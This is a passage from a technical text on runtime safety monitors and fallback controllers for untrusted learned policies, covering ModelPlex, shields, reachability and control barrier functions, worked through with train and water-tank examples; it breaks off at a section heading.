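The proof concerns a model, and a real system may depart from it. In *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer considers what a monitor could check in each part of the safety formula. It can check the initial condition once and refuse to switch the system on if the condition fails. Checking Safe comes too late, because a violation means the system is already unsafe. The monitor can check every decision against Ctrl and override those that don't comply. The true physics can't be read from source code, so for Plant the monitor can only compare observations with the model's predictions and start the best available fallback when they disagree.

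Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, turn these checks into monitors with proofs of correctness. Their running example is a water tank with level x and capacity m. The controller picks a flow f, which is positive when water comes in, and gets another turn within ε seconds. It may pick any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

With a capacity of 100 litres, a level of 95 and a turn every ten seconds, it may let in at most half a litre per second.

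The tank also shows why a monitor should not simply check whether the current state satisfies the invariant. The invariant here is 0 ≤ x ≤ m, the same as the safety condition. A level of 95 litres satisfies it, but an inflow of one litre per second would bring the tank to 105 litres before the next turn. Checking whether the *next* state is safe failed for the train but works for the tank, because water in this model has no momentum. Closing the inlet stops the rise at once, so every safe state is recoverable.

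ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The formulas below use a plus sign to mark a value after the relevant step and omit a minor side condition on the plant.

| Monitor | When it runs | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | at the start of a cycle, on the last two measurements | ⟨(Ctrl; Plant)*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺) |
| Controller monitor | after the controller decides, before the valves move | ⟨Ctrl⟩ (f = f⁺) |
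| Prediction monitor | at the same point | ⟨Ctrl⟩ (f = f⁺ ∧ [disturbed Plant] 0 ≤ x ≤ m) |

The *model monitor* checks whether the latest change in the system matches a possible run of the model. If the tank held 95 litres and water came in at half a litre per second for four seconds, it should now hold 97 litres. A reading of 98 means the model no longer describes this tank, so the proof no longer applies to it. The diamond is the right symbol for this test because one matching run is enough to pass.

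The *controller monitor* checks whether the proposed flow is one that the verified controller could have chosen. It does not look ahead, because the guard in Ctrl already contains the result of looking ahead.

The *prediction monitor* allows the plant to deviate from the model by a limited amount. If the true flow can differ from the chosen one by 0.05 litres per second, the largest acceptable inflow at 95 litres falls from 0.5 to 0.45. In the monitor's formula, a diamond requires the decision to be one of the permitted ones, and a box inside it requires *every* disturbed continuation to preserve the invariant. The boxed part is the acceptance test, including its condition "for every w".

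Mitsch and Platzer simulated a faulty controller with a two-second cycle and the first two monitors. After four seconds the controller monitor detected an excessive inflow, and the fail-safe action drained the tank. Between the twelfth and fourteenth seconds, an unmodelled inflow of 1/20 disturbed the level. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller's decision had been correct. The model monitor detected it at the next measurement, and the disturbance was small enough for the fail-safe action to keep the tank from overflowing. A larger disturbance could have made the tank overflow within those two seconds. The prediction monitor is meant to guard against this, but it requires a bound on the deviation in advance.

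### Turning a modal formula into arithmetic

A computer in a control loop cannot evaluate a formula with loops, open choices and differential equations in a few milliseconds. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover beforehand to rewrite the formula step by step until only arithmetic is left. The steps for the tank's model monitor are as follows.

1. Remove the repetition. If a single pass through Ctrl and Plant explains the measurements, then "any number of passes" explains them too.
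2. Replace the free choice of f with "there is an f", and the guard with an ordinary condition: there is an f such that −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε and the plant can produce the measured values.
3. Replace the differential equation with its solution. After T seconds the level is x + fT, so the formula now begins "there is a flow f and a duration T".
4. Insert the measurements. The flow must be f⁺ and the duration must be t⁺, so both "there is" quantifiers disappear.
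5. Eliminate the last quantifier, which requires the level to be non-negative at every moment in between. The level changes at a constant rate, so checking the beginning and the end is enough.

The result is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

This is an unusual use of a theorem prover because the proof is meant to fail, since nobody can prove that every pair of measurements fits the model. The prover reduces the claim as far as it can, and whatever it cannot prove becomes the condition that the monitor checks while the system runs. It is easy to make mistakes when writing this condition by hand. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of reading t := 0 in the program and concluding that the measured time should be zero, although the clock has been running since that assignment.

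The division of labour is useful because deciding whether a formula of real arithmetic holds for *all* values can take time doubly exponential in the formula's size, while evaluating it for *given* values takes time proportional to its length. The finished controller monitors are also short. Mitsch and Platzer count 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators for the tank, 78 for a cruise control, 108 for a ground robot that avoids collisions and 163 for a system that enforces speed limits. For models without nested loops, with solvable differential equations and constant disturbances, they prove that an algorithm can always construct the monitor and check its correctness. Their 2016 article left open the final translation into machine code, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adds a verified tool for that step.

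Removing the repetition changed the formula's meaning, since measurements several cycles apart may satisfy the original formula but not the new one. The new formula is still safe to use because it implies the original. Any formula that *implies* the required one is a sound test, meaning that it never accepts a proposal the required one would reject. It can, however, raise false alarms by rejecting safe proposals. On the train, "accelerate only if at least 131 metres remain" is sound as long as the train never exceeds 20 m/s, because even at that speed the exact test needs only 130.75 metres. At 10 m/s, however, the exact test needs only 40.75 metres, so the simple rule rejects safe acceleration whenever the remaining distance is between 40.75 and 131 metres. A weaker formula can accept proposals that the required one would reject, as the rejected candidates showed.

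The monitor must also allow for rounding, because floating-point arithmetic is slightly inexact and a comparison near the boundary could come out wrong. Mitsch and Platzer therefore compute with intervals that are certain to contain the true values, and the monitor accepts only if the comparison holds for the whole interval. This also makes the test a little stricter than necessary.

### When a computable monitor and fallback exist

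These examples worked because someone had written a suitable Ctrl. In general, Lemma 3.1 of Feng and colleagues requires that Ctrl contain no loops, differential equations, quantifiers, boxes, diamonds or function symbols that take arguments. Ctrl is therefore a finite combination of assignments, choices and arithmetic tests.

- There is a computable monitor, which takes a state and an action and returns true exactly when Ctrl permits that action in that state.
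- If Inv is a condition for which Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩true is valid, there is also a computable fallback, which returns a permitted action for every state that satisfies Inv.

The monitor follows the choices that the action encodes and evaluates the tests along the way. The fallback can search for values that pass all the tests, which is a decidable problem because the tests are plain arithmetic. The search may be slow, so in practice the designer names the fallback explicitly, such as full braking for the train. Feng and colleagues see no difficulty in this because anyone who proves that a permitted action always exists must know of one.

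The lemma guarantees that the two components exist, but not that they keep the system safe. A Ctrl that always allowed acceleration would also satisfy the lemma. Safety comes from discharging three *proof obligations* before the system runs.

| Obligation | Meaning | On the train, with Inv ≡ d ≥ v²/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inv → Safe | the invariant contains only safe states | v²/4 is never negative, so d ≥ 0 |
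| Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv | every permitted action preserves the invariant | braking reduces d and v²/4 equally; the guard covers acceleration |
| Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩true | some action is always permitted | braking has no guard |

The system must also start in a state that satisfies the invariant. The safety formula then follows by induction over the decision cycles. Feng and colleagues add an obligation for quantities that the system estimates as it runs. They build on Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method that places such monitors around reinforcement learning.

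The obligation that some action is always permitted is easy to overlook. If we delete the braking option from the train's controller, the other two obligations still hold. At 10 m/s and 30 metres, the guard forbids acceleration, so Ctrl has no runs, and the box formula is true because no run can violate it. The monitor would reject the only available action with no fallback. Kabra and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of a solution and call it crucial because it guarantees that a fallback exists.

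If the obligations hold, the states that satisfy Inv are safe and form an invariant set under the fallback, so they all belong to R(β). R(β) may also contain states that do not satisfy Inv, because a designer may choose a smaller invariant that is easier to prove. In that case, a monitor that checks whether the next state satisfies Inv is sound but stricter than the exact test. For the train, the states that satisfy Inv are exactly those in the recoverable set.

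### Requirements other than staying safe

A designer may also want the train to reach its platform, or to keep below a certain speed until it has cleared a set of points. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) treats such requirements as a game between two players, traditionally called Angel and Demon. Angel makes the controller's choices, and Demon makes the environment's. The order of moves determines the order of the quantifiers, so the notation shows what each player knows when choosing. As before, the controller must always have at least one action available. For use at runtime, the paper also restricts the solutions to those that let an action be checked in polynomial time.

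*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps the familiar monitor and fallback but replaces the safe set with a formula about the whole course of events. Its monitor intervenes only when the proposed action would make the formula impossible to satisfy. This guarantees that the requirement can still be met, but not that it will be. If a train has to reach a platform but has no deadline, it can always stand still for another minute and still be able to get there. The monitor would never intervene, and a train that kept waiting would never arrive. The paper's theorem therefore guarantees success only for formulas that have no "until" operator or that put a time limit on every "until". With a time limit, the monitor has to intervene once further waiting would make the formula impossible to satisfy.

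## The safety proof, premise by premise

The proof obligations for the train's controller are a special case of an argument that works for any monitor with a fallback. The argument takes a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in its premises, several of which are easy to overlook.

### The theorem and its proof

Let R be a set of safe states. It may be R(β) itself or a smaller set that is easier to compute. Suppose that

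- the system starts in R;
- whenever the test accepts an action a in a state s of R, f(s, a, w) ∈ R for every w in W;
- f(s, β(s), w) ∈ R for every s in R and every w in W.

Then the monitored system is in a safe state at every decision, whatever the untrusted policy proposes.

The proof is by induction over the decisions. At the first decision, the system is in R by assumption. Now suppose it is in R at some decision. If the monitor accepts the proposal, the next state is in R because the test is sound. If the monitor rejects it, the next state is in R because the fallback, starting in R, never leads out of it. The system is therefore in R at every decision, and all states in R are safe.

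The monitor rejects a proposed action because the state it would lead to might not be recoverable. The monitor already established that the current state is recoverable one step earlier, when it accepted the previous action or let the fallback act.

If R is exactly R(β), the third condition holds automatically, because a fallback that keeps the system safe from now on also keeps it safe from the next step on. For any other set, the condition needs a proof. In his proof for a monitor that simulates the fallback, Bastani says this step "clearly" holds but does not prove it.

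The fallback does not have to act after every rejection. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), a planner first looks for a rewarding sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states, and the fallback acts only if the planner finds none. The induction still holds because it requires only that the executed action lead into R, and the fallback guarantees that such an action exists.

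The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted policy, so it holds even against an adversary who knows the monitor's formula and always picks the most harmful action the monitor will accept.

### Nine premises

The three conditions above concern a mathematical model with separate decision times. A guarantee about a real machine needs six more.

| Premise | What must hold | On the train |
|---|---|---|
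| Recoverable start | the first state lies in R | d ≥ v²/4 when the monitor starts |
| Sound test | every accepted action leads into R | the guard allows for a full second of acceleration |
| Closure | the fallback never leads out of R | braking reduces d and v²/4 equally |
| Available fallback | the fallback has an executable action in every state of R | the brakes respond at every speed |
| Safety between decisions | the system passes only through safe states on its way to the next decision | the train cannot cross the limit and come back |
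| Correct model | the real next state is f(s, a, w) for some w in W | the brakes deliver 2 m/s² |
| Known state | the monitor evaluates the test for the actual state | the readings of d and v are exact |
| Action in time | the chosen action takes effect when the model assumes | the brakes grip at the start of the second |
| Correct code | the program computes the test and the fallback as written | no rounding error or overflow changes the result |

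Errors in the model, the sensed state or the timing take many forms and need separate remedies. Any one of the first five premises can fail on its own, and even a small failure is enough to cause an accident.

**Recoverable start.** The proof assumes that the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. Suppose an engineer switches the monitor on when the train is 30 metres from the limit and moving at 12 m/s, a speed at which it needs 36 metres to stop. The monitor rejects every proposal and the fallback brakes at once, but the train still passes the limit at √(12² − 4 · 30), or about 4.9 m/s. Bastani rules this out by requiring the system to start in a terminal set, which is a stronger condition than the proof needs.

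**Sound test.** Suppose a programmer forgets the extra half metre that the train covers while accelerating and writes the test as d − v ≥ (v + 1)²/4. At 10 m/s, the test then requires only 40.25 metres instead of the correct 40.75. With 40.5 metres left, the monitor lets the train accelerate, and a second later the train has 30 metres left at 11 m/s. It needs 30.25 metres to stop, so it passes the limit at 1 m/s.

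**Closure.** The designer computes R for the full brakes, but the operator installs the gentle fallback, which brakes at 1 m/s². With 25 metres left at 10 m/s, the train is in R, and the monitor correctly rejects acceleration. After one second of gentle braking, the train has 15.5 metres left at 9 m/s. Even the full brakes would now need 20.25 metres to stop it. If the driver keeps asking to accelerate, the gentle fallback keeps braking, and the train passes the limit at about 7.1 m/s.

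The faulty test "the next state is safe" is unsound if R is the recoverable set. If R is the whole safe set, the test is sound, but braking can lead out of R, which violates closure.

**Available fallback.** The fallback looks up its braking command in a table that covers speeds up to 20 m/s. The train is moving at 21 m/s with 115 metres left, and full braking would stop it in 110.25 metres. The monitor rejects the driver's proposal, but the table has no entry for 21 m/s, so no command reaches the brakes. After a second of coasting, the train has 94 metres left and can no longer stop in time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) points out that no shield can exist where there is no safe action, and that in practice the designer then has to lower the safety requirement if possible.

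**Safety between decisions.** Suppose the train must also keep off a level crossing while its gates are open. The crossing is one metre wide and four metres ahead, and we treat the train as a point. If the train accelerates from 10 m/s, it will be 5.5 metres past the crossing at the next decision. The train is in a safe state at both decisions, and the limit may be far away, but it runs over the crossing in between.

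Desai and colleagues include this last premise in their theorem for SOTER by covering every moment in an interval, not just its ends. Every Δ seconds, their monitor checks whether any possible sequence of actions could take the system out of R within 2Δ seconds, rather than examining individual proposals. It leaves the untrusted controller in charge only if no sequence could. The second Δ gives the safe controller time to act at least once before the system can leave R. The theorem assumes nothing about the untrusted controller's code, but the monitor's check requires the full set of actions the controller could output.

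This test is more cautious than one that checks only the proposed action. For the train, with Δ equal to one second, the worst case is two seconds of acceleration. From 10 m/s, the train would cover 22 metres in that time and then need 36 to stop, so the fallback takes over from the driver when less than 58 metres remain. Checking only the proposed action would allow the train to accelerate with as little as 40.75 metres left.

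### Recursive feasibility

Control engineers know the same induction from *model predictive control*. At each step, the controller plans the next N steps so that they respect all constraints, executes only the first action, and then plans again from the new state. It may, however, reach a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. A controller is *recursively feasible* if having a plan that satisfies the constraints at one step guarantees that there will be one at the next.

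The usual proof constructs the next plan from the old one. At 10 m/s with 30 metres left, the controller can plan to brake the train for five seconds and stop with five metres to spare. A second later, it can use the remaining four seconds of braking and add one second of standing still. In general, the controller drops the action it has just executed and appends one that keeps the system in the terminal set. Having a plan corresponds to being recoverable, and the shifted plan establishes closure by showing that the next state also has a plan.

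Bastani describes a monitor built on this idea, Wabersich and Zeilinger's *model predictive safety certification*. The monitor lets the learned policy act only if a plan would exist after its next action. Otherwise, the system follows the predictive controller from the present state, for which a plan is known to exist. The monitor may find a different plan each time, so it can accept states that a single fixed fallback could not handle. It must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Bastani notes that work on this approach has focused on linear systems, where the problem is tractable.

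The shifted plan is guaranteed to work only if the system ends up where the old plan predicted. If wet leaves weaken the brakes for a second, the train will be closer to the limit and moving faster than planned, and the remaining four seconds of braking may not be enough. To cover disturbances, the proof needs either extra margins in the plan or a fallback that specifies an action for every state in R.

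### From formula to machine code

A correct formula can still be translated into an incorrect program. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that carries the safety proof from a model in differential dynamic logic to machine code.

The chain first generates a *sandbox*, a loop that runs the usual decision cycle with ModelPlex-generated checks on the controller and the plant. Bohrer and colleagues prove that every run of the sandbox from a permitted start is safe, provided that the checks and the fallback are correct. A correct fallback is one whose own action passes the monitor's check in every state that satisfies the invariant, a condition that covers both closure and availability.

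Next, the chain replaces real numbers with intervals, as ModelPlex does. The endpoints here are 32-bit integers. Intervals leave some comparisons undecided, and the sandbox treats these as rejections. For instance, if x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, the intervals don't determine whether x < x + y. Finally, a compiler with its own correctness proof translates the sandbox into machine code.

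Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot that started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One of its untrusted controllers was designed to jump to the top speed of 25 centimetres per second near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 centimetres and stopped the robot at about 2.6 centimetres. The model assumed that the robot could stop instantly, so the experimenters built its real stopping distance of about 2.5 centimetres into the distance measurement.

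Bohrer and colleagues still have to trust the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a hand-written parser, and a solver for real arithmetic. They also assume that the untrusted controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory and that the sensor and motor drivers work as specified. If a sensor reading contradicts the model, the sandbox leaves its loop and the guarantee no longer holds.

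### What the theorem leaves open

Even a monitor that rejects every proposed action satisfies the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee that the train will arrive or travel quickly.

A sensible test can also cost a good deal of performance. Banerjee and colleagues describe an agent with an obstacle between it and its goal. The learned policy steers too close, the fallback brakes, and the agent stops in front of the obstacle, although it could have driven around it. They measure such losses as *recovery regret*:

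RR = E[ I(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, β(s))) ]

Here I(s) is 1 in states where the fallback takes over and 0 elsewhere. V\*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from s, and Q\*(s, β(s)) is the highest obtainable if the fallback chooses the first action. E is the average over the states the monitored system visits. The version with a planner has the same safety proof as the ordinary version, but on the paper's 13 benchmarks it earned 29 per cent more reward after training and intervened 76 per cent less often.

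The theorem also takes the safe set as given. If someone enters the limit 100 metres too far down the line, the monitor will enforce the wrong limit. With software, the error can be harder to see. A rule may forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file, but the program may be able to send them in many ways, some of them obscure. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider uses this example to show that a formal rule captures the intended one only if its definition of "send" includes them all. He recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, or running it on test scenarios, and looking for results that conflict with what people meant.

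### Why "never" is easier to enforce than "eventually"

Schneider's main result, published in 2000, explains why the theorem is about avoiding something. He studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule, as firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms do. He proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, a technical term for rules where every violation occurs after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later.

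The monitor can check only what has happened so far. "The train never passes the limit" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment and is final. "The train eventually reaches the platform" is not a safety property, because a train that is still waiting could yet arrive. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but the seller can still stop without delivering.

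A deadline changes this, and Koenighofer and colleagues count a rule that a drone must reach its target within 30 minutes as a safety property. But Schneider shows that not every safety property can be enforced. If a rule limits how many *seconds* a user may wait for a resource, time keeps passing even after the monitor stops the program, so the monitor cannot prevent a violation. If the limit is instead set in program steps, stopping the program prevents the violation.

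Basin (2012) refines Schneider's framework to overcome several of its limitations. For physical systems, it matters which events a monitor can prevent and which it can only observe. A monitor for the train cannot simply halt the driver's program, as Schneider's monitors would, because the train would keep rolling.

Monitors with more ways to intervene can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied *edit automata*, monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Suppose a policy requires any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds the program's actions, letting the program continue as if they had been executed, and releases them once the program performs the audit. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions are released, so the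 policy still holds.

This method works for rules that an execution satisfies repeatedly, such as rules about completed transactions. It fails for the rule "every opened file must eventually be closed" if the program can always open a new file before closing the previous one. The files would then never all be closed at once, so the monitor could never release what it has held back.

It also fails for actions that must take effect in the world before the program can continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply. The monitor cannot simulate sending the email and then decide whether to send it based on how the program uses the reply. Similarly, it cannot hold back ten seconds of acceleration until it has confirmed that the train will reach the platform. Edit automata therefore add little for vehicles and robots.

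A trusted fallback can still ensure that some things eventually happen. SOTER, for example, requires the safe controller to always bring the system, within a finite time, to states where the untrusted controller can take over again. Desai and colleagues prove their safety theorem without this condition. It keeps the fallback from staying in control forever, but it does not guarantee that the untrusted controller will then finish the mission.

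### Does the guarantee only move trust?

One objection to the approach is that it proves less than it seems to, because it replaces the assumption that the policy behaves well with nine other premises. People no longer have to trust the policy, but they do have to trust the model, the safety requirement, the fallback and the monitor's code. Bohrer's project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* acknowledges that "all bets are off" if the real system does not follow the model.

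The usual reply is that the things we must now trust are smaller and easier to examine. The idea comes from computer security, where a small *kernel* protects a much larger system. Rushby (1989) concluded in *Kernels for Safety?* that a kernel can also give rigorous guarantees against certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something harmful rather than failing to do something useful. Wika and Knight argue in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* that engineers can verify a small kernel instead of large amounts of application software.

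This reply is convincing for the train. The monitor checks a single inequality that depends mostly on the braking rate, which engineers can measure on a test track. Nobody can determine a learned driver's future behaviour from its parameters in the same way. The model can also leave out much of what the driver has to know. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a drone's shield can ignore features such as the temperature and the destination if they have no bearing on safety.

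The reply is weaker when the requirement is hard to write down. An inspector can check a braking distance, but perhaps no one can list every way a program could send a message. A small model can also contain a serious error, and the monitored system may be especially likely to expose it. A driver rewarded for arriving early has an incentive to stay as close to the monitor's threshold as it can, where even a slight overestimate of the braking rate is enough to let the train pass the limit.

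## Computing the recoverable states in advance

The train's recoverable set can be found with one line of algebra, because the train needs v²/4 metres to stop under constant braking. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute the set before deployment. They can solve a game on a finite model, solve a differential equation, or find a function that satisfies a certain inequality everywhere. The monitor then only has to look up whether the next state is in the set.

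### Deleting states from a finite model

If a model has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the viability kernel by elimination. It starts with all safe states, K₀ = S, and in each round deletes every state in which no action is certain to keep the system in the set:

K_(i+1) = {s ∈ K_i : there is an action a such that f(s, a, w) ∈ K_i for every w in W}.

There are only finitely many states to delete, so eventually a round deletes nothing. Every remaining state then has an action whose possible successors all remain too, and a policy that picks these actions never leaves the set.

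A train on a grid, with whole-number distance and speed, is a small enough example to work through by hand. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the train then moves forward by its new speed. At speed 3 with one cell left, the train moves two cells even if it brakes, so the first round deletes this state. With two cells left, braking brings the train to the limit at speed 2, which is still a safe state, so the first round keeps speed 3 with two cells left. The first round also deletes the state at the limit with speed 2, because that train must move at least one more cell. The second round therefore deletes speed 3 with two cells left. At speed 3 with three cells left, the train can move two cells, then one, then none, so no round deletes this state.

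| Speed | Distance required at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The monitor can read the permitted actions from the last column. At speed 3 with six cells left, accelerating would leave two cells at speed 4, but that speed needs six cells. Keeping the speed would leave three cells at speed 3, which is just enough. The driver may therefore keep the speed or brake, but may accelerate from speed 3 only with ten or more cells left.

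Computer scientists call this a *safety game* between the system, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks disturbances. The surviving states are the system's *winning region*. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as starting with the set of unsafe states and adding every state from which the environment can force the system into that set. This takes time proportional to the size of the model's graph.

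Solving the game also gives a fallback β, which can take any action that survives the elimination. For this fallback, R(β) equals K. If the designer has already chosen a fallback β, running the same elimination with β(s) as the only action allowed in each state s gives R(β) instead of K.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used such games to protect learning agents. The method needs a safety requirement written in temporal logic and an *abstraction*, a coarse finite model of everything the environment might do. It turns both into automata and solves a game on pairs of states, one from each automaton.

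Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre per second flows out, and between one and two flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Every safe level was recoverable in the earlier tank example. Here, opening the valve could add six litres before it may close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The state must also include the time since the last switch, which the automaton for the requirement tracks. The game has 602 states in total.

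The winning region can be used to build two kinds of shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice can prevent. Both the proof and the protection assume that the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If it doesn't, the game counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. A designer who wants the fallback to take over in that case has to add a separate check that the environment still matches the abstraction.

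Computing the shields took little time in their experiments.

| Task | Requirement | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | avoid walls; never stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | avoid walls and a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | avoid walls | 2 s |
| Water tank | keep the level within bounds; hold each valve setting | under 1 s |

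In the grid worlds, only the unshielded robots ended up with negative rewards. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The last experiment used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out but must not surface early unless it has picked up a diver. The shielded submarine never broke either rule and performed the same as the unshielded one.

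These games were small because the shields used little of the state. The only input to the car's shield was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. In *Seaquest*, the agent received the full screen, while the shield took the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. When the requirement depends on many quantities at once, an abstraction this small may not exist.

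### A value for every state

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* handles continuous states and continuous time. It gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from the state s to the nearest violation, with a negative sign if s itself is a violation. For the train, ℓ is simply d. The *value function* is the smallest ℓ that the system will ever reach if the controls do their best and the disturbances do their worst:

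V(s) = min over disturbance strategies, max over controls, min over times t ≥ 0, of ℓ(s_t).

Full braking is the train's best choice, so V(d, v) = d − v²/4. At 10 m/s with 30 metres left, the value is 5 because the train would stop five metres before the limit. With 20 metres left, it is −5 because the train would stop five metres past the limit. The states with V ≥ 0 form the viability kernel, and the rest are irrecoverable. Some authors reverse the sign.

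Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that the number turns a game that is merely won or lost into one with a score, which a differential equation can describe. In the equation, f stands for the rate at which the state changes, not for the next state:

∂V/∂t + max_a min_w ∇V · f(s, a, w) = 0.

A solver starts with V = ℓ and works backwards in time. At each step it keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so a state that becomes irrecoverable stays irrecoverable. For safety without a time limit, the solver continues until V stops changing. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) uses only this converged function.

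The solution provides a fallback policy, which picks the action that attains the maximum in the equation. For the train, V is the number of metres the driver still has in reserve, and ∇V · f equals −v(1 + a/2). Full braking keeps V constant, holding the speed reduces it by v metres per second, and accelerating at 1 m/s² reduces it by 1.5v metres per second.

A train that always followed this fallback would never use any of its reserve, so it would brake all the time. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) describes the usual remedy, a *least restrictive* control law that leaves the untrusted policy in control until V is close to zero, then switches to the fallback. The threshold for switching depends on how often the monitor decides. One second of acceleration from 10 m/s uses up 15.75 metres of reserve, so a monitor that decides once a second has to act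 when V falls below 15.75 metres. At 10 m/s, this is equivalent to the 40.75-metre threshold found earlier.

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) calls V the least conservative safety certificate a system can have, because V marks out the whole viability kernel.

### What a grid costs

Solvers usually store V at the points of a grid. With 100 points per axis, the grid has 10⁴ points for the train's two variables, 10⁸ for four variables and 10¹⁶ for eight. Storing 10¹⁶ values at four bytes each would take 40 petabytes.

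Graphics processors have made the computation very fast for problems with few variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds. With four variables and 31 points per axis, or about 920,000 cells, their solver takes 16 milliseconds. With 51 points per axis it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the interval between updates on a robot that updates 30 times a second. They say they "only move the constants", since the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. But the speed could let a robot recompute the set of recoverable states when conditions change, whereas earlier applications computed it once, typically over minutes or hours. Weekly and Bayen leave to future work a test comparing a safety filter that recomputes the set with one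 that uses a precomputed set.

Some systems split into parts whose value functions can be computed separately. For two trains on separate tracks, which have four variables between them, this takes 2 × 10⁴ cells instead of 10⁸. Bansal and colleagues report methods that also work when the parts share some variables or controls, and that gave exact sets for a quadcopter model with ten variables. Where an exact split is impossible, the designer can treat a variable from another part as a disturbance, which gives a smaller set that is still safe.

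A grid solution approximates V, and the error matters most near V = 0, where the monitor's decision changes. Weekly and Bayen found that single-precision arithmetic alone changed the classification of up to 0.1 per cent of cells in their four-variable problems. They recommend treating a thin band around the boundary as uncertain. To give a strict guarantee, a monitor has to reject states in that band.

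### Control barrier functions

*Control barrier functions* avoid computing V by using any function that has the right property. A function h qualifies if all states with h(s) ≥ 0 are safe and, in each of them, some available control satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The reserve h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The system therefore cannot leave the set.

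Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built this condition into a controller that solves a small optimisation problem as it runs. In a safety filter, the problem is to find the control u closest to the proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and the limits on u.

In many machines, the rate of change depends linearly on u, so the constraint is linear too. This makes the problem a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly.

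Suppose the train can choose any acceleration between −2 and 1 m/s². With h = d − v²/4 and α(h) = h/2, the constraint becomes v(1 + a/2) ≤ h/2. The table shows what happens at 10 m/s if the driver always asks for full acceleration. For comparison, the last column shows a filter that monitors continuously and applies the brakes only when V reaches zero.

| Distance left | h | Barrier filter executes | Switching filter executes |
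|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 30 | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | 0 | 1 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 | −1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

The barrier filter intervenes earlier but more gently, and the designer can adjust this through α. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method converts a convex set, within which some control can keep the system, into a barrier function with one parameter that sets how early the filter acts.

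The inequality must hold at every instant, but a controller that decides once a second cannot ensure this. With α(h) = h, the filter allows full acceleration at 10 m/s with 40 metres left, although accelerating for a whole second and then braking to a stop takes 40.75 metres. In discrete time, the condition should be h(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(s), for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and h = V, this is the acceptance test, and a smaller γ makes the filter act sooner.

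### When the controls are limited

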